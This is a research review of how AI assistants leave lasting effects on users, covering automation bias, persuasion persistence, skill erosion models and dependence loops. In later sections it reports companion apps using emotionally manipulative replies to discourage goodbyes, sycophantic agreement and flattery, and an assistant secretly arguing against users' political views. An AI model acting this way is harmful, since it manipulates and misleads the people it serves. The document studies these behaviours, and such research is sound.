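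In the second of three experiments, people with the AI got 35% of those images wrong, compared with 6% of people working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, the first group still got 18% wrong and the other group 5%, so a little under half of the extra errors remained. People who had used the AI also tended to repeat its mistake on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, even though it had never made recommendations for such images.

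The third experiment is more worrying because participants' own skill did not reliably protect them from the AI's errors. One group first classified 40 images alone and got 7% of the critical ones wrong. When they then received the AI's recommendations, their error rate rose to 37%. About 81% of participants in this experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the recommendations, so many people followed an assistant they knew to be fallible.

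Vicente and Matute describe the effect as long-term, but they tested people in the same session, minutes after the AI's last recommendation. Some participants may have needed time to start looking carefully again, and their errors might have disappeared by the next day.

The effect appeared again when Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the experiment with a new control group in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants with the AI got 35% wrong, compared with 4% in the control group. Once the AI was off, the rates were 24% and 6%. A short warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes seemed to help, since participants who had read it got 15% wrong after the AI was off. The researchers take this as evidence that the warning works because 15% was not significantly different from the control group's 6%, but it was not significantly different from the unwarned group's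 24% either. An earlier experiment in the paper gives the warning better support, because warned participants made significantly fewer errors overall.

Professionals may also pick up an AI's way of deciding. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and others in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong's team thinks the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. In the laboratory, Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgements grew more biased as they repeatedly interacted with a biased system, and that people can learn from a machine without being fully aware of it. The manager's case is similar, since she can't say where she got her opinion of the penalty clause.

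### Moral judgement, humility and writing

Two small trials found no fading of chatbots' influence over two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people talked to a chatbot that tried to change their moral judgements and to a neutral one. On an index of movement in the intended direction, people moved 0.11 further with the persuasive chatbot straight afterwards and 0.13 further two weeks later. The later result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043), so the increase is probably noise, and a larger study is needed to confirm that the effect lasts.

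*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a trial with 400 people. A reflective conversation with an AI raised intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's own beliefs may be wrong, by 0.187 points relative to a control group. The measured advantage was the same 14 days later, but given the margin of error, up to about half of it could have been lost.

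Akbulut and colleagues found that participants were more accepting of friendship with AI after five days. This change would belong with these results if it lasts beyond the week of the trial.

It is harder to tell whether AI has a lasting effect on how people write. Researchers have found that people who use ChatGPT to generate ideas produce ideas that are more alike. Doshi and Hauser showed that evaluators rated stories as more creative when the writers had been given story ideas by an AI, but that these stories were also more similar to one another. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), which summarises this work, notes that most such research studies people while an AI is giving them suggestions. The similarity may therefore come entirely from the suggestions and disappear when people write alone. To find out whether it persists in a writer's vocabulary or ideas, researchers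 would have to collect new work from the same people weeks after they stopped using AI.

### How much remained

The table leaves out the trial of personal advice, because people can't have followed advice at the moment they receive it. It includes a pilot study on views of social media from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Paid participants discussed social media and mental health with an assistant that either presented the benefits or gave a balanced account. All effects are differences from a comparison group, and SD stands for standard deviation.

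| Study | Measure | Effect at first | Delay | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023 | Extra errors | 29 points | Minutes | 13 points | 45% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, no warning | Extra errors | 31 points | Minutes | 18 points | 58% |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgements | 0.11 | 2 weeks | 0.13 | All |
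| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Humility | 0.19 | 2 weeks | 0.19 | All |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Policy views | About 10 points | 1 month | About 4 points | 36–42% |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Views of social media | 0.17 SD | 9 weeks | 0.03 SD | 16% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy views | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 1.9 points | 14% |

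Except in the tests given after a few minutes, the share falls as the delay grows. But the trials differ in too many other ways for the rows to form a single forgetting curve. The two trials with no loss are also among the smallest.

### Why some effects last and others fade

Psychologists have found that attitudes people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner. In their 2026 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore expected AI's persuasive effect to fade faster than that of human persuaders, because AI's long, rapid messages left people little time to think of objections. They found no sign that it did. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the share of the human persuaders' effect that lasted could plausibly be anywhere from none to about a quarter.

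Practice could also make an effect last. In the tissue experiments, people gave a wrong answer themselves several times, rather than only reading it. The manager likewise rehearses her opinion of the penalty clause whenever she writes a letter objecting to it.

How long an effect on opinion lasts probably also depends on what people hear afterwards. In the social media pilot, the overall effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks and to between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following weeks. The effect lasted better on one item: people who had heard the one-sided case were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 standard deviations at first and still by about 0.10 eight weeks later. People often hear claims that social media is harmful but seldom see a report of what scientists as a group believe, so they may have met little that corrected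 this impression. However, the estimates for single items are noisy, and this one had shrunk to 0.07 a week after that.

The assistant in the pilot also stopped arguing for social media after about a week. The manager's assistant keeps the same policy all year, so if its explanations favor one side, it won't correct that bias.

A belief can have permanent effects if someone acts on it before it fades. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice has still left it after forgetting the argument. But a small action may have no lasting effect. In another part of the 2026 trial, a conversation with AI led people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another £1 and could detect no effect of the conversation on how much they donated.

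Lasting opinions are also a poor predictor of behaviour. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the models and strategies that changed people's attitudes most were not the ones that changed their behaviour most. People who learned more from a conversation changed their attitudes more, but this didn't make them more likely to act.

Influence may also stop when the situation that produced it ends. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which some patients could consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor. Their doctors prescribed less in categories where overuse is common and ordered more diagnostic tests. But the doctors did not change how they treated patients who had no access to the chatbot, and their practice showed no lasting change after the experiment. They seem to have been responding to what each patient asked for.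 The doctors weren't using the chatbot themselves, so the result is better evidence of second-hand influence than of influence on users.

### From one conversation to years of use

Nearly all of these trials measured one conversation, or a few, that researchers had arranged and paid for. Velez and colleagues studied more ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search and other common features that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the assistant secretly argued against some participants' views on it.

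Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations. Hidden persuasion moved people who had trusted the assistant before the experiment somewhat more than those who hadn't (0.060 versus 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

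This is strong evidence that a hidden instruction of this kind has little effect on a typical user's politics. It is weaker evidence that repeated influence can't accumulate, because most people don't often talk to an assistant about basic income, so there was little repetition. On average, the assistant argued its assigned side in only 1.2 conversations per person, and more than half of participants never had such a conversation. When the assistant mentioned basic income, it typically spent about 54 words on it.

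People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded, which is evidence against the effect accumulating. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would find to make the argument. The third of participants with the most predicted openings heard it 1.9 times on average and the third with the fewest heard it 0.8 times, but the effect was about the same in both groups. The groups differed by only about one brief mention, though, so any added effect would be hard to detect.

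The most important difference between the manager's case and this trial is that she raises penalty clauses herself, as part of her job, and has read about forty explanations of them in a year. Nobody has measured the effect on her, but the one-month results allow a rough estimate. Suppose each explanation moves her opinion by 1 point out of 100 and 40% of any shift remains after a month. If shifts fade at a constant rate and she reads an explanation every nine days, her opinion levels off about 4 points from where it started. If she then stops using the assistant, almost all of that shift fades within a year.

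The ten-month results suggest that the effect may not fade at a constant rate. If it kept fading as fast as in the first month, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14%. Perhaps most of a shift fades quickly while a small part hardly fades at all. If 15% of each 1-point shift is permanent and the rest fades fast enough to leave 40% in total after a month, forty explanations move the manager by about 9 points, and 6 of those points remain a year after she stops.

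The two sets of results come from different experiments with different models, so the slow-fading part may be smaller than this or may not exist. In the social media pilot, the decline over nine weeks was close to what a constant rate would produce. The calculation also assumes that the fortieth explanation moves her as much as the first, although she has probably heard most of its arguments before. Hackenburg and colleagues call for trials to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound these effects. Researchers would have to repeat the conversations for months, stop them, and then keep measuring the effect long enough to tell how much of it lasts.

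## When dependence feeds on itself

The estimate of how far the manager's opinion could drift was based on her reading explanations of penalty clauses at the same rate, whatever her opinion became. Her dependence on the assistant, however, may change how much she uses it. If she finds letters harder to write alone, she has a reason to give the assistant more of them, and she then gets less practice. Her dependence could then level off or keep growing.

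### Settling and compounding

Let *h* be a user's dependence at the start of a week, on a scale with no natural unit. During the week a fraction *d* of it fades, and each of her *u* sessions adds an amount *a*. She starts the next week at

*h*(next) = (1 − *d*)*h* + *au*

If *u* is constant, dependence levels off at *au*/*d*, where the weekly gain and loss balance. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real user. With *d* = 0.10, *a* = 0.02 and two sessions a week, dependence settles at 0.4. After a busy or quiet spell moves it away from that level, half the difference disappears in about 7 weeks.

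Now let use rise with dependence:

*u* = *u*<sub>0</sub> + *kh*

Here *u*<sub>0</sub> is the number of weekly sessions she would have anyway, and *k* is the number she adds for each unit of dependence. Putting this into the first equation gives

*h*(next) = (1 − *d* + *ak*)*h* + *au*<sub>0</sub>

The extra sessions cancel part of the fading, so dependence settles at *au*<sub>0</sub>/(*d* − *ak*). With *u*<sub>0</sub> = 2 and *k* = 3, the net fading is 4% a week instead of 10%, and dependence settles at 1.0. At *k* = 5, the extra sessions cancel all of the fading, so dependence rises by 0.04 every week, without limit in the linear model. When *k* is above 5, it rises by more each week.

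The table follows users who start with no dependence.

| *k* | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | After a year | Final level | Half of a disturbance fades in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 17 weeks |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 1.30 | 2.0 | 34 weeks |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 2.08 | None | Never |

Dependence compounds in every row except the first, but it grows without limit only in the last. The rows are almost the same after four weeks, so the month-long trials of attachment were too short to reveal a loop of this size, even if their participants were in one.

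Records of use can't settle the matter either. The manager has five sessions a week out of routine, so her *u*<sub>0</sub> is 5 and her *k* is 0. A colleague with *u*<sub>0</sub> = 2 and *k* = 3 also ends up at five sessions a week, and both have a dependence of 1.0. If a difficult project raises their dependence above that level, the manager loses half of the excess in 7 weeks and the colleague in 17.

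All of this happens with no memory in the machine, because the user carries *h* from week to week.

### Two stable states

Real use doesn't rise in a straight line with dependence. Suppose the colleague's work calls for two sessions a week, and she adds four more once her dependence passes 1 because she would rather not write even short letters alone. At two sessions a week her dependence moves toward 0.4, and at six it moves toward 1.2, so the level it reaches depends on whether it starts below or above 1. Both levels are stable, since her dependence returns to either one after a small disturbance.

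A temporary change can move her from the lower level of dependence to the higher one. If a dispute raises her use to eight sessions a week for six weeks, her dependence climbs from 0.4 to 0.96, then drifts back once the dispute is over. If the dispute lasts seven weeks, her dependence reaches 1.03 and keeps rising to 1.2, even though her workload has returned to normal.

Hysteresis means that a cause has to go back well past the point where its effect began before the effect reverses. If the colleague's workload rises slowly, she moves to the higher level when it passes five sessions a week. When it falls again, she stays there until it drops below one. If her work calls for two sessions a week, she could therefore be at either level, depending on her history.

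### Skill and delegation

That example was built to have a jump at 1. Several models published in 2026 derive two stable states from how skill and reliance affect each other. Their basic versions treat the AI as fixed, so any effect of past use comes through the people who use it.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow a learner's skill *S* and the share *p* of tasks she gives to an AI whose own skill is *A*. All three lie between 0 and 1, and they change as follows:

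d*S*/d*t* = *S*(1 − *S*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *S*) − Δ*pS*]

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *S*)² − (1 − *A*)²]

In the first equation, the tasks she does herself build skill and the tasks she delegates erode it, at a relative rate Δ. In the second, she delegates more if her typical error is larger than the AI's, and κ sets how quickly.

When the learner always delegates the same share *p* of her tasks, her skill settles at a single level, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*). With Δ = 2, delegating a fifth of her tasks leaves her with two thirds of full skill, and delegating half leaves her with one third. When she adjusts the share to what she observes, the intermediate levels are no longer stable, and she ends up either fully skilled and working alone or unskilled and delegating everything. If *A* is 0.5, a learner whose skill is also 0.5 is at the dividing line when she delegates a third of her tasks.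 Delegating slightly less leads her to full skill, and delegating slightly more leads her to delegate everything.

When the AI is more capable, more learners lose their skill, and the loss stays hidden for longer because delegating improves their results at first. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI eventually performs worse than if she had never had it. But the proof assumes that practice eventually makes everyone better than the AI. If the AI is better at a task than any person, someone who always delegates it loses the skill but doesn't get worse results, at least while the AI is available.

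The model's key assumption is that users rely on the AI according to the performance they observe. But a user who has stopped checking sees little of that performance, and Beacock and colleagues found that daily users kept returning after serious errors. In Huang and Vishnoi's variants of the model, overestimating the AI made the unskilled outcome more likely. If people also learn by studying the AI's work, those who delegate everything keep some skill, but the model still has two possible outcomes.

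*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) models how a single user's skill changes as a tool becomes more or less available, on a scale from 0 to 1. As availability rises, a competent user keeps her skill up to about 0.87, after which it collapses. It returns only when availability falls below about 0.38.

Which of the two figures applies depends on what the person knew beforehand. Someone who never learned the task fails to become competent once availability passes 0.38, while someone well trained keeps the skill up to 0.87. The manager wrote letters for years before she had an assistant, so she could stay competent at a level of availability that would stop a trainee from becoming competent. Prior training protects the skill only when users can reconstruct the tool's workings in their heads, as they can with a map. If the tool is opaque enough, even experts lose the skill.

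Krakauer's result depends on the temptation to use the tool rising sharply once skill falls below a certain point, here half its maximum. The values 0.87 and 0.38 come from parameters chosen to illustrate the model, so they are not estimates for any real tool.

### A threshold in AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, ask how capable an AI has to be before its users' skill collapses. Their equation for skill, in the same symbols, is

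d*S*/d*t* = α(*S* + ε)(1 − *S*)(1 − *p*) − β*Sp*

In a model by Park and colleagues, practice raises people's skill and delegating to an AI lowers it. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's capability was below 0.80 of an expert's. Average skill was 0.59 when capability was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The researchers put the threshold for this drop at about 0.85. They also compared AI models with experts on four benchmarks and found that GPT-4 had reached 0.86 in March 2023, though they warn that benchmarks may overstate real competence.

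The threshold comes from the simulations. In the equations, the skilled state remains stable until the AI matches a fully skilled person. In the simulations, chance events push some people across the dividing line before the AI reaches that level, and as they delegate more, others follow.

The collapse is hard to reverse because Park and colleagues assume that learning requires existing skill. With ε set at 0.01, someone whose skill has fallen to zero relearns very slowly at first. Recovery takes 78 units of time in their calculations, compared with 28 when ε is 0.25. But a beginner also starts from zero, so the same equation would make first-time learning just as slow. People who once had a skill probably relearn it faster than beginners learn it. Krakauer cites a theory of forgetting in which a skill can become hard to retrieve while much of it remains stored.

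The model's fit to data is weaker evidence than it looks. Park and colleagues estimated β separately for school mathematics, colonoscopy, satellite navigation and flying, but each estimate rests on a single observed decline, which some value of β will always reproduce. The colonoscopy estimate uses the disputed Polish result. They also fitted the skill equation to 102 national scores in the PISA mathematics tests for 15-year-olds, using each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation. The equation explained 95% of the variation, but because delegation came from the adoption data, the fit does not test whether lost skill leads to more delegation, which the threshold depends on. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states.

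### Lost skill as a cost of leaving

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses the term "individual memory" for the way a person's skill depends on her own past use of AI. Two people may use AI in the same way today but differ in skill, because one started last week and still has years of expertise, while the other has relied on AI for a long time and lost hers. They can differ this way even if the AI has no record of either of them.

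Economists use the term "switching cost" for what a customer pays to change products, such as for new equipment or training. Lost skill differs because it doesn't burden the user when she starts using AI, only when she stops and has to work with whatever skill she has left. In Lambiotte's model, skill shrinks by a constant fraction per week of AI use, so the loss grows with use but can't exceed the skill she started with.

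The feedback in the model comes from people copying each other. Each person either works alone and earns an amount equal to her skill, which is at most 1, or uses AI and earns a fixed benefit *b*. From time to time she looks at a random colleague and tends to copy whoever earns more. A group of experts takes up AI only when *b* exceeds 1. If skills didn't erode, the group would give AI up as soon as *b* fell below 1. With erosion, it gives AI up only when *b* falls below 0.32, because anyone who tries working alone starts with almost no skill and usually returns to AI before regaining it.

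That lower threshold depends on how fast people relearn. Doubling the relearning rate raises it from 0.32 to 0.49, while the rate of skill erosion has no effect on it. Faster erosion does make it easier to lock a group in. Lambiotte raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then restored it. Assuming people reconsider their use about once a week, the group always recovered from 15 weeks at the higher value and never from 17. Those runs gave skill a half-life of about three and a half weeks. With a half-life close to Krakauer's estimate of 48 days for mental skills, the critical period lengthens to about 21 weeks.

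The model's key assumption is that people compare what others earn now and don't work out how they themselves would fare after switching. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data. The two stable states also come closer together when AI works better for skilled users, because a user who lets her skills decline then gets less out of the AI too.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which AI-assisted work also loses value as more people use similar tools and their output becomes alike. Two stable states exist only if skill erosion outweighs this loss of originality. In the main example, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI rises to 0.925 and falls again only when the benefit drops to 0.325. Originality could matter a great deal to a novelist, but a letter about a late delivery loses little value by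 resembling other letters, so this effect would do little to limit the manager's use of AI.

A population can also split into skilled and unskilled workers without anyone copying anyone else. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) assumes that workers choose how much effort to make, that effort builds skill, and that skilled workers are better at judging unreliable AI output. Under some conditions, skilled workers then put in more effort and gain more skill, while unskilled workers put in less. Better AI assistance can also lower productivity in the long run, because workers respond by making less effort. Workers in the basic version consider only the immediate payoff, but in a model by Caosun and Aral, described in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), even someone who foresees the loss can rationally accept it.

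### Which links researchers have measured

The effect of a session on skill, *a* in the recurrence, was a loss in some studies and a gain in others. Liu and colleagues found small short-term losses. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews other trials in which people had access to a chatbot. In one by Barcaui, with 120 participants, those who had used it without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In one by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, access raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had asked for explanations gained most. For users like them, *a* could be negative, in which case more sessions would make them less dependent.

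Researchers know more about how skills fade without practice than about how people regain them. Krakauer uses a meta-analysis of 53 studies to estimate half-lives of about 48 days for mental skills and 106 days for physical ones. The *d* in the recurrence is the rate at which a dependent user recovers. Lambiotte's model suggests that this rate matters more than the rate of fading for whether people can reverse their dependence, but few studies have followed people as they relearn a skill after relying on AI.

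The loop exists only if *k* is above zero, meaning that becoming more dependent on the assistant makes a person use it more. The closest experimental evidence is about search engines. Krakauer cites work by Storm and others in which people who had used the internet to look up some answers were more likely to use it for later questions. This effect could be simple habit, without any loss of ability.

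*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reports that newer staff and those with lower customer ratings used the AI's suggestions more. This fits the models, but the experiment compares workers with different levels of skill, so it doesn't establish that a worker who loses skill will start to use AI more. The newer staff may simply have had more to gain from it.

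Companion apps provide some longer-term evidence. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, which would happen with or without a loop. It is more telling that people who used the app mainly for companionship used it more intensively a year later, by about 0.4 standard deviations, than people who had used it equally intensively at the first survey but for other reasons. How much users had confided in their chatbots did not predict how intensively they used them later. The study was observational, so a difficult year could explain both why people sought companionship and why they used the app more.

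Loneliness could also make dependence feed on itself, if using a chatbot makes people lonelier and lonely people use it more. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use became lonelier afterwards. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more use, but more use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that turning to AI for companionship can "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness". The evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness is weaker than the evidence for the reverse, since it rests on one question in an exploratory study.

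Some companions may raise *k* by asking for more contact. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions whose messages expressed needs and made the user feel responsible for meeting them. One woman's companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved him. A companion could send such messages without remembering anything about the user, and a fond user would have more reason to respond than an indifferent one.

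*How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* (2026) measured a day-to-day loop between AI use and confidence, using diaries that Chinese design students kept on 14 teaching days. On days after they had used AI more than usual, students felt slightly more capable (0.043 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of use), and on days after they had felt more capable, they used it slightly more (0.059). Multiplying the two figures gives a direct return of about 0.003 standard deviations of further use for each extra one, so this loop would add very little to use over a term. It also doesn't require students to lose any skill.

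No study has measured skill, reliance and later use together in the same people for long enough to see whether they have two stable states. Krakauer proposes making a tool more available and then less available to the same people, to see whether their skill returns at the same level of availability at which it was lost. To measure *k* more directly, researchers could give a random half of a group of habitual users several weeks of practice at writing letters without the assistant, then count how often each half opens it when free to choose. If practice doesn't reduce use, lost skill isn't driving it.

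### What holds growth back

Dependence can't grow forever, because a user has only so much time in a week. If the user in the last row of the table has time for at most 20 sessions a week, her dependence can't exceed 4. That is still ten times the level of a user whose sessions stay at two a week. At work, the limit is usually the number of tasks, since the manager can't delegate more letters than she receives.

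Many people also get bored. Few participants in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* kept using the chatbot after the trial, and more than half of those who did stopped within two weeks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using Character.AI within about a year. Heavier users were less likely to stop, so light users seem more likely to leave out of boredom. Boredom may also do little to limit attachment, since participants in the UK trial became sadder at parting from warm models even as they found them less engaging.

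A failure that the user notices can reduce her trust, and an outage makes her practise. In Park and colleagues' simulations with AI capability at 0.90, average skill was 0.13 when the AI never failed and 0.35 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Even with these outages, users lost about two thirds of full skill, and few would accept a tool that was down that often. Singh, Ghosh and Dai similarly find that workers can build the most skill with a system that usually works but sometimes fails.

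Rival products limit dependence on one company more than dependence on AI. If the manager moves to another assistant, she can keep delegating her letters, so her lost skill doesn't become a problem until she tries to do without AI altogether. Attachment may tie users to a particular product more strongly than lost skill does, since the companion users studied by Hwang and colleagues warmed quickly to a new chatbot but still found their own harder to replace.

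Deliberate practice acts on the loop most directly, because it makes dependence fade faster. If regular practice raises *d* from 0.10 to 0.12 in the worked example, dependence settles at 2.0 for the user with *k* = 5 instead of growing without limit, and at 0.67 instead of 1.0 for the user with *k* = 3. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring two fifths raised it to 0.53. If their parameters are right, a rule of one day a week without AI would still leave most of the skill lost.

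Employers have a reason to impose such rules, because they need people who can do the work when the AI fails. Singh, Ghosh and Dai list some that organisations already use, such as requiring workers to handle a minimum number of cases alone before they get access to AI, or to commit to a judgement before consulting it. Their model suggests that a firm whose staff can't easily leave would invest most in its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn. If workers can move between firms, the firm may instead invest most in the most skilled of those who are still worse than the AI, because a job that builds skill attracts them most. The manager's trainee could then get less practice than the manager, although in Krakauer's model the trainee needs it first.

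## How a system with no memory can push in one direction

A user can grow more dependent on an assistant without being steered toward any particular outcome. If an assistant with no memory does push her in a consistent direction, the push can come from the model's fixed policy, what she writes, notes she brings with her, or the way the provider trains the next model.

### A constant tilt

Suppose an assistant's explanations lean slightly against penalty clauses, and each one moves the manager's opinion by 0.05 points on a 100-point scale. If nothing fades, 400 explanations move her by

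400 × 0.05 = 20 points

If each explanation is equally likely to push her either way, most of the pushes cancel out. After *n* random pushes, the typical distance from the starting point is √*n* times the size of one push, which here is

√400 × 0.05 = 1 point

The explanations don't all have to push her the same way. If 55% push her one way and 45% the other, the first group outnumbers the second by 40, which moves her 2 points, about twice the typical random drift.

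Constant pushes have less of an advantage over random ones when their effects fade. If a tenth of the total fades before each new explanation, constant pushes level off at 0.5 points, while random ones typically leave her about 0.1 points from where she started. Constant pushes then have about four times the effect of random ones, instead of twenty times. Most opinions formed in conversation do fade, so 20 points is an upper limit for pushes of this size.

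A tilt also matters more when many people use the same model. Human advisers lean in different directions, so their influences partly cancel across a population. If a million users each received 400 random pushes, their average opinion would typically move by about 0.001 points. If they all used a model with the same tilt, the average would move by 20 points.

Forgetting helps keep the tilt constant. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' stated positions change as text builds up in the context window. Ten rounds of debate with another model shifted 54.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Reading long political texts shifted 27.2% of Grok 4's stated beliefs about political issues. A system without memory can drift like this during a long session, but the next session starts from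 the original position. A system that kept the manager's past conversations might gradually move toward her view or away from it.

### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Researchers have measured a behaviour in companion apps that needs no memory. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected replies to 1,200 farewells, 200 on each of six apps. A language model wrote the user's side of each conversation, which was four messages followed by a goodbye. The researchers used a new account or a fresh chat each time so the apps could not draw on earlier conversations.

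Five of the apps sometimes answered with emotional pressure to stay. The rate averaged 37.4% across the five, with 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, never did this. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

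In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After a plain goodbye, they stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four replies kept them for between 42 and 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained part of the extra engagement, but enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

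These replies affect how long a session lasts, but they may weaken users' ongoing relationship with the app, and longer sessions add up only if people come back. In another experiment, the replies made people more inclined to stop using the app. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, De Freitas warns companies that the tactics can drive users away in the long run.

A fixed rule can also affect some users more than others. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, people said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations, but the rate exceeded 50% among some of the longest ones. An app that treats every goodbye the same way will therefore put the most pressure on its most engaged users, without having to identify them.

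### Flattery, trust and the wish to return

Flattery is a more common bias, and it seems to make people more willing to return. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily "sycophancy". In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. When Reddit users had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

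The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with GPT-4o. They instructed one version of the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the first, flattering version reported 8% more trust in its competence and 9% more in its morals, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They described the model as objective about as often as the other group did, so many may not have noticed the flattery.

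These figures may overstate the effect of ordinary flattery, because the researchers told the other version to find fault with people. A neutral assistant might have earned almost as much trust as the flattering one. The study also measured whether people intended to return after a single conversation, not whether they did.

Some tests also count validation and positive language as flattery. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, point out that these are signs of receptiveness as well, which helps people talk to each other when they disagree. They made language models substantially more receptive without making them defer more on substance.

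Flattery can push different people toward different opinions. A landlord and a tenant who describe the same dispute may each hear that they are right. Both may then trust the assistant more and want to use it again, and these effects can build up in both. How often the assistant flatters users also varies by topic. According to figures from Anthropic that Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, while rates were generally lower for other topics.

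### History that shows in a message

The user sets the direction in which a flattering system pushes, so the system can respond to a history it never stored. An early session changes the user slightly, which affects how she words her next question. The model's fixed policy produces a different reply to the new wording, and that reply changes her again.

In the earlier notation, let *h* stand for the user's carry-over and *q*(*h*) for what she writes in that state. The model samples its reply from

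*y* ~ *f*<sub>θ</sub>( · | *q*(*h*))

Her next *h* depends on the current *h* and on *y*. The weights θ stay constant, so the history is entirely in *h*. Similarly, a simple thermostat keeps no record of yesterday's heating, but it responds to today's temperature, which yesterday's heating affected.

On day 1, the manager might ask what a penalty clause means and whether it is reasonable. By day 250 she thinks such clauses are unfair and asks for a letter objecting to "this unfair penalty". If the assistant tends to accept a user's framing, it will write a one-sided letter, which will make her a little more certain of her view.

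Models can respond strongly to such cues. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models short biographies in which users stated their views, then asked questions with two possible answers. The finished models chose the answer that fitted the user's views in 92% to 94% of cases, compared with roughly 50% if they had ignored the biography. In another test, a simulated user disputed the models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models switched to a wrong answer in 43% to 68% of cases. A user who has become more certain of an opinion is probably more likely to dispute a correct answer.

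A message shows only part of a person's history. If the manager has lost practice at writing difficult letters and her trainee never learned to write them, both may send the same request. The model then generates a reply from the same range of possibilities for each of them, although the manager needs a reminder and the trainee needs teaching.

A memory feature can supply the missing background, but it can also make a model agree with users too readily. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and counted replies that agreed with users when they should have corrected or challenged them. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of such replies by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversations that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person wasn't the user, while long analytical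 text slightly lowered it. Some of the added agreement may come from the personal tone of the stored text, regardless of what it says about the user.

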